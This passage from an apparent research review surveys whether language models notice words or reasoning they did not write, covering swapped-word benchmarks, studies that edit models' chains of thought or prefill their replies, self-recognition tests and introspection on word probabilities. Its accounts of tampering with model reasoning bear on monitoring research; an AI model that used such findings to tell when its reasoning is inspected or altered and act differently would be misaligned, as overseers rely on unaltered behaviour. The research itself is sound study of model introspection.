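Models with a larger rise in surprisal were not more likely to comment. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the rise and the flagging rate is about −0.2. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-largest rise and flagged 3 per cent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had less than half that rise and flagged 46 per cent. The correlation between the rise and derailment is 0.4, but it falls to 0.1 without gpt-oss-20B, which has the highest value on both.

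Model family predicted flagging better than size did. Three of the five models that flagged most are Qwen2.5 models, and a fourth is built on one. Within Qwen2.5, the versions with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters flagged 46, 33 and 45 per cent. Reasoning training raised the rate slightly in two matched pairs, from 3 to 5 per cent in one and from 33 to 42 in the other. Commenting on an odd word may therefore be largely a habit learned in training, separate from whether the model's probabilities change in response to the word.

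The "Mandela effect" trials were meant to give the models a hint. On average, the phrase raised flagging from 16 to 22 per cent and derailment from 78 to 89 per cent, but individual models varied widely. Qwen2.5-14B's flagging rate rose from 46 per cent for ordinary objects to 78 per cent in these trials, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 45 to 10 per cent.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The derailment figures are hard to interpret because the swap itself makes a reply look incoherent. If six instances of "the" become "cello", a judge could reasonably call the text incoherent even if the model wrote every other word as it would have anyway. The judges could also rate replies in which the software replaced each "the" only after the model had finished, and the share they called derailed would be the baseline.

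The swap also interferes with a model's attempts to explain it. Qwen2.5-32B, answering a question about leap years, wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", because the software changed the word the model was trying to name. Cetoli leaves "the" unchanged after a quotation mark so that models can mention the word, but this doesn't help a model that omits the quotation marks.

Even so, a model could in principle have inferred the swap. If the network gives "scarf" a probability of one in a million where "the" belongs, and outsiders replace one word in 10,000 with a word chosen from 100 object names, then one "scarf" is as likely to come from an outsider as from the sampler. A second "scarf" makes tampering more likely still, but by a smaller factor, because a word that has appeared once becomes more probable. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain why the models almost never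 mentioned a substitution. But the inference requires a model to consider tampering, and nothing in the conversation suggested it.

The baseline for the rise in surprisal is a different problem. Cetoli compared the eight tokens after each swap with the average over a whole clean answer. Many answers begin with "The", so those eight tokens often include the opening of the reply, where a model may be less certain than it is later. Comparing them with the eight tokens after each "the" in the clean answer would remove this bias. Cetoli acknowledges that continuing the unaltered text for eight tokens at each swap would be more thorough.

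If the rise remains after that correction, it will fit the earlier experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey, who appended tokens of chosen rank and found that more surprising ones raised the entropy of the next prediction. Cetoli's benchmark does not record the surprisal of the swapped word, so its results can't show whether models react more strongly to a word with a probability of one in a million than to one with a probability of one in a thousand.

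Cetoli's experiment has other limits. "The" was the only trigger word, and replacing it with a noun usually breaks the grammar, which makes the swap more obvious than most word changes. All the models had to fit on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, and several ran with coarsely rounded weights, which may have changed their behaviour. Models with a reasoning mode ran with default settings, which may not have switched it on. The three judges are language models also among the 19 tested, and Cetoli says human labels would be preferable for at least some of the replies.

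### Edited reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told models that someone might have modified their reasoning, whereas Cetoli's models had no reason to look for tampering. The researchers edited a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before its answer, in a random half of cases, and asked the model to say yes or no to whether its reasoning had been modified. They tested gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B on questions from a graduate-level science test, a broad test called MMLU-Pro, and a mathematics competition.

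The models' accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, often not by a statistically significant margin. Without the warning, it stayed at chance. The models struggled even when the researchers deleted the whole second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. They did about as well or worse in a variant where they received the edited first half, finished the reasoning themselves, and had to note any changes as they went.

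The small samples make modest effects hard to detect. With about 200 questions, as in the two larger sets, a measured accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. The competition had only 30 problems, so the margin is about 18 points and the higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks.

The result for replaced reasoning contrasts with Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that each of five models had its lowest entropy on its own replies. A network's predictions can differ depending on who wrote the text, but the models Napa and colleagues studied rarely used such a difference to reach a correct verdict.

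They also tested whether a model is better at judging its own reasoning than another model's. They made the same edits to a chain of thought from a different model and told the tested model that another model had written it. On MMLU-Pro, none of the four models differed significantly between the two conditions, and two were more accurate on the other models' reasoning. With 200 questions per condition, the test could easily have missed a true difference of less than about 10 points. The other two question sets gave mostly similar results, although DeepSeek V3.2 was much better at detecting inserted steps in other models' reasoning than in its own.

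Napa and colleagues conclude that models detect edits through a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning, and their examples of successful detection fit this explanation. Qwen3 noticed that the letters of the answer options were shuffled in the reasoning. Kimi noticed that a list of options jumped from G to I, and that a paraphrased sentence began "Option D suggests" when the sentences about every other option followed the pattern "This means". A careful person could have found all three without knowing which words the model was likely to write.

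In a separate test, the researchers told the models how one step of the reasoning had been changed and asked which step it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models found an inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases, but this step was always the same irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When the researchers deleted or paraphrased a step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

Of these edits, the paraphrase is most like an unlucky draw, since it replaces plausible words with other plausible words. If a model could tell which tokens it had considered unlikely, a paraphrased step might stand out as a cluster of them. The low accuracy suggests that these models did not do this, though a good paraphrase may consist mostly of words the model would also have found likely. Napa and colleagues did not report the surprisal of the edited steps, which would have shown whether that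 was the case here.

Another test replaced the Amazon sentence with one that was about the problem but did not follow from the previous step. The models detected these insertions at well below chance. This is odd, because a model that always answers "not modified" should score about 50 per cent when half the examples are untouched. The drop in detection compared with the Amazon sentence is informative, but the exact score should be treated with caution.

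Earlier, less formal work had similar results. According to Napa and colleagues, Cywiński and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

### Style as the main clue

Claude models have done better at detecting text that is not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models either-or questions, such as whether they would pick indie games or blockbuster games. The questions were harmless so that a model would not disown a text just because it was harmful. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen, placing it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer,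 or as a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether any of the text came from someone else, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 9 to 35 per cent of the inserted texts, depending on where they appeared. It never gave that answer for text it had written. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on inserted and genuine text, was 55 to 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Detection was best for inserted reasoning. Of the eight models in the main comparison, only the three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above chance, and the other four almost never answered "not me".

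Accuracy rose when the researchers allowed the model to reason or described the insertion in more detail in the question, and under the most favourable conditions Opus 4.5 detected 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning. Warning models beforehand also raised detection, but it produced more false alarms on genuine text. The low figures for Opus 4.5 may therefore partly reflect caution about disowning text, as well as difficulty telling inserted text from genuine text.

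To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. Compared with versions in the tested model's own style, the odds of detecting the reworded text were 4.7 times as high for Opus 4.5, 5.7 times for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 times for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 9 per cent to 32 per cent.

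Arguing for the option that the model had not picked in any of seven attempts multiplied the odds by 1.7 to 1.8 for the Claude models, much less than a change of style did. For Gemini 3 Flash, a change of position multiplied the odds by 3.7, while a change of style had no effect.

A model might notice an unfamiliar style because many of the tokens are slightly surprising, or because it learned its own style in post-training. Wang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. Either way, the evidence of style comes from a passage of 15 words or more, whereas a single sampled "pear" changes one word and leaves the style intact.

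Models are poor at recognising their own style in a single text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write texts of about 100 and 500 words and then asked each model whether it had written a given text. Each model had written a tenth of them, so a model that always answered "no" would score 90 per cent. The models averaged 82.1 per cent on the shorter texts and 72.3 per cent on the longer ones. When they had to pick the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

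Part of this failure has little to do with style. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 per cent of those texts. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 in its reasoning, saying that OpenAI had not released it yet. A model can't pick its own name from a list if its training data predates that name.

The two studies also set different tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test, the inserted passage usually came just before text that the model wrote itself, so a change of style in the middle of a reply could reveal the insertion. Bai and colleagues' models had nothing to compare the text with.

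A model that can detect an insertion when asked will usually not mention it otherwise. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models for the probability that the turn was not genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced turn a higher probability than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. But when the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they rarely did.

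### Stated and actual word probabilities

None of these tests asked a model how likely a word was. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) came closest in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 4,000 pairs of words. Each pair came with the beginning of a text that either word could continue. They compared the probabilities each model computed for the two words with its answer when asked which word was the better continuation.

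The first quantity is the gap in log probability between the two words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, after the opening text $C$:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \ln p(w_1 \mid C) - \ln p(w_2 \mid C) .$$

For "apple" and "pear" in the five-fruit example, this gap is 2.0. The second quantity, the stated gap, comes from the model's answer to the question, which had to be "1" or "2". The researchers took the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. They asked once with the words in each order and averaged the results, since models often favour one position. If the model picks "apple" with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.90 in the other, the stated gap is the average of 2.94 and 2.20, or 2.57.

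One pair is too little evidence, so the researchers computed how closely the stated gaps tracked the real ones over 1,000 pairs. A close match alone would not show that a model uses its own probabilities to answer, because most models give higher probability to some of the same words. They therefore compared each model's stated gaps with the real gaps of every other model too, including near twins such as copies of OLMo-2 whose training started from different random numbers. If a model uses its own probabilities, its stated gaps should match its own real gaps better than they match a near twin's.

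The more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probability gaps, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own. After the researchers adjusted for similarity, a model's answers matched its own gaps slightly worse than expected. The pattern held in all four collections of text and among the largest models alone. In the same paper's grammar experiment, the correlations never exceeded 0.25.

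Questions in two of the collections, from Wikipedia and recent news, had a correct answer, and the larger models nearly always picked it by either method. Those results could show little about a model's knowledge of its own quirks, so the researchers added two more collections, one of grammatical nonsense and one of random word sequences. The models couldn't use general knowledge to find a right answer there, so a link between their answers and their own probabilities would have been easier to see.

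The wording of the question is the weakest part of the design. A model asked which word is a *better* continuation might sensibly judge quality, even if it could also report which word it had found more likely. Asking directly which word the model would have been more likely to write would be a fairer test of its access to its probabilities. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger or closed models might succeed where these failed. The models tested date from before mid-2025.

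### Words the sampler picked itself

In the experiments on swapped words, edited reasoning and prefilled replies, someone other than the model supplied the text. In the word-prediction experiment, the model compared two words it had not written. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have let a sampler produce an unlikely token and then asked the model about it. The closest is the temperature experiment by Song and colleagues, following Comșa and Shanahan. Its sentences came from the sampler, but the models judged the temperature setting for a whole sentence and were not asked about any particular word.

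Some papers describe the improbable tokens that samplers produce, and most of these tokens are less conspicuous than "canoe". *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examined low-probability tokens in models' reasoning. The most frequent were either interchangeable openers, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", or expressions of doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". A list of the most frequent tokens favours common words, so it would leave out oddities that each occur only once. Still, the results suggest that a typical unlikely token would not make a reader suspicious.

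*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that sometimes produced gibberish in the middle of its reasoning, including a stray Tibetan token in an otherwise coherent passage. The developers flagged a token if it was of a rare kind and its log-probability was at least 2 nats below uniform, which means it was at most about a seventh as likely as it would have been if every token were equally likely. In the worst test version of the model, 19.9 per cent of responses contained such a token. At these positions, the three likeliest tokens typically had a combined probability of 0.7, leaving 0.3 spread over all the others. The developers think the sampler landed on one of the many unlikely tokens by chance, and suggest min-p sampling as a remedy.

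In one of the developers' examples, the model was describing a sequence of brackets when the sampler picked a placeholder for an unused slot in the vocabulary. The model kept writing about brackets and did not mention the placeholder. This resembles Cetoli's experiment, but with a token at least as odd, and one picked by the sampler rather than inserted by an outsider. It is only one example, and the developers did not ask the model about the token.

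At high temperatures, odd tokens become frequent enough to ruin a text. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) made models write 16,000 tokens and scored successive stretches out of 10. At a temperature of 1, the first stretch scored about 5 with every method of removing unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 2, it scored 3.8 with min-p but between 1 and 2 with top-p, top-k or no cut-off, where the text was nonsense from the first paragraph. The paper attributes long-run failure to small sampling errors that each move the text further from what the model can handle. Cetoli's derailed replies may have failed in a similar way, but a drop in quality does not show whether a model could have identified the tokens that caused it.

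Inserted words differ from sampled ones mainly in being much less probable. Suppose each of Cetoli's 100 objects has a probability of one in a million where "the" belongs. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would then produce one of them about once in 10,000 such positions, and a top-p of 0.95 would normally exclude them all. By contrast, the chatbot's "pear" appears in one reply in 50. Detection rates for "canoe" or a sentence about the Amazon therefore probably overstate how often models would notice an ordinary unlucky draw. Napa and colleagues' results for paraphrased steps are probably a better guide.

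Researchers can insert improbable words instead of waiting for the model to sample them, since the network computes the same thing in both cases. If a chatbot says "pear" in about 2% of its replies, collecting 500 sampled "pears" would take about 25,000 replies, but researchers could append "pear" to 500 contexts themselves. They need to choose each word about as often as the sampler would, rather than picking only very improbable ones.

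Researchers would also have to tell whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities or common sense, which favours "apple" over "pear" too. A better test would use contexts in which two closely related models disagree, with one giving "mango" a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.05. The researchers would append "mango" for both and ask each whether it had been likely to write that word. If the first usually answered yes and the second no, their answers would have to depend on something other than the shared text. If both gave the same answer, they would probably be judging how well "mango" fits the sentence.
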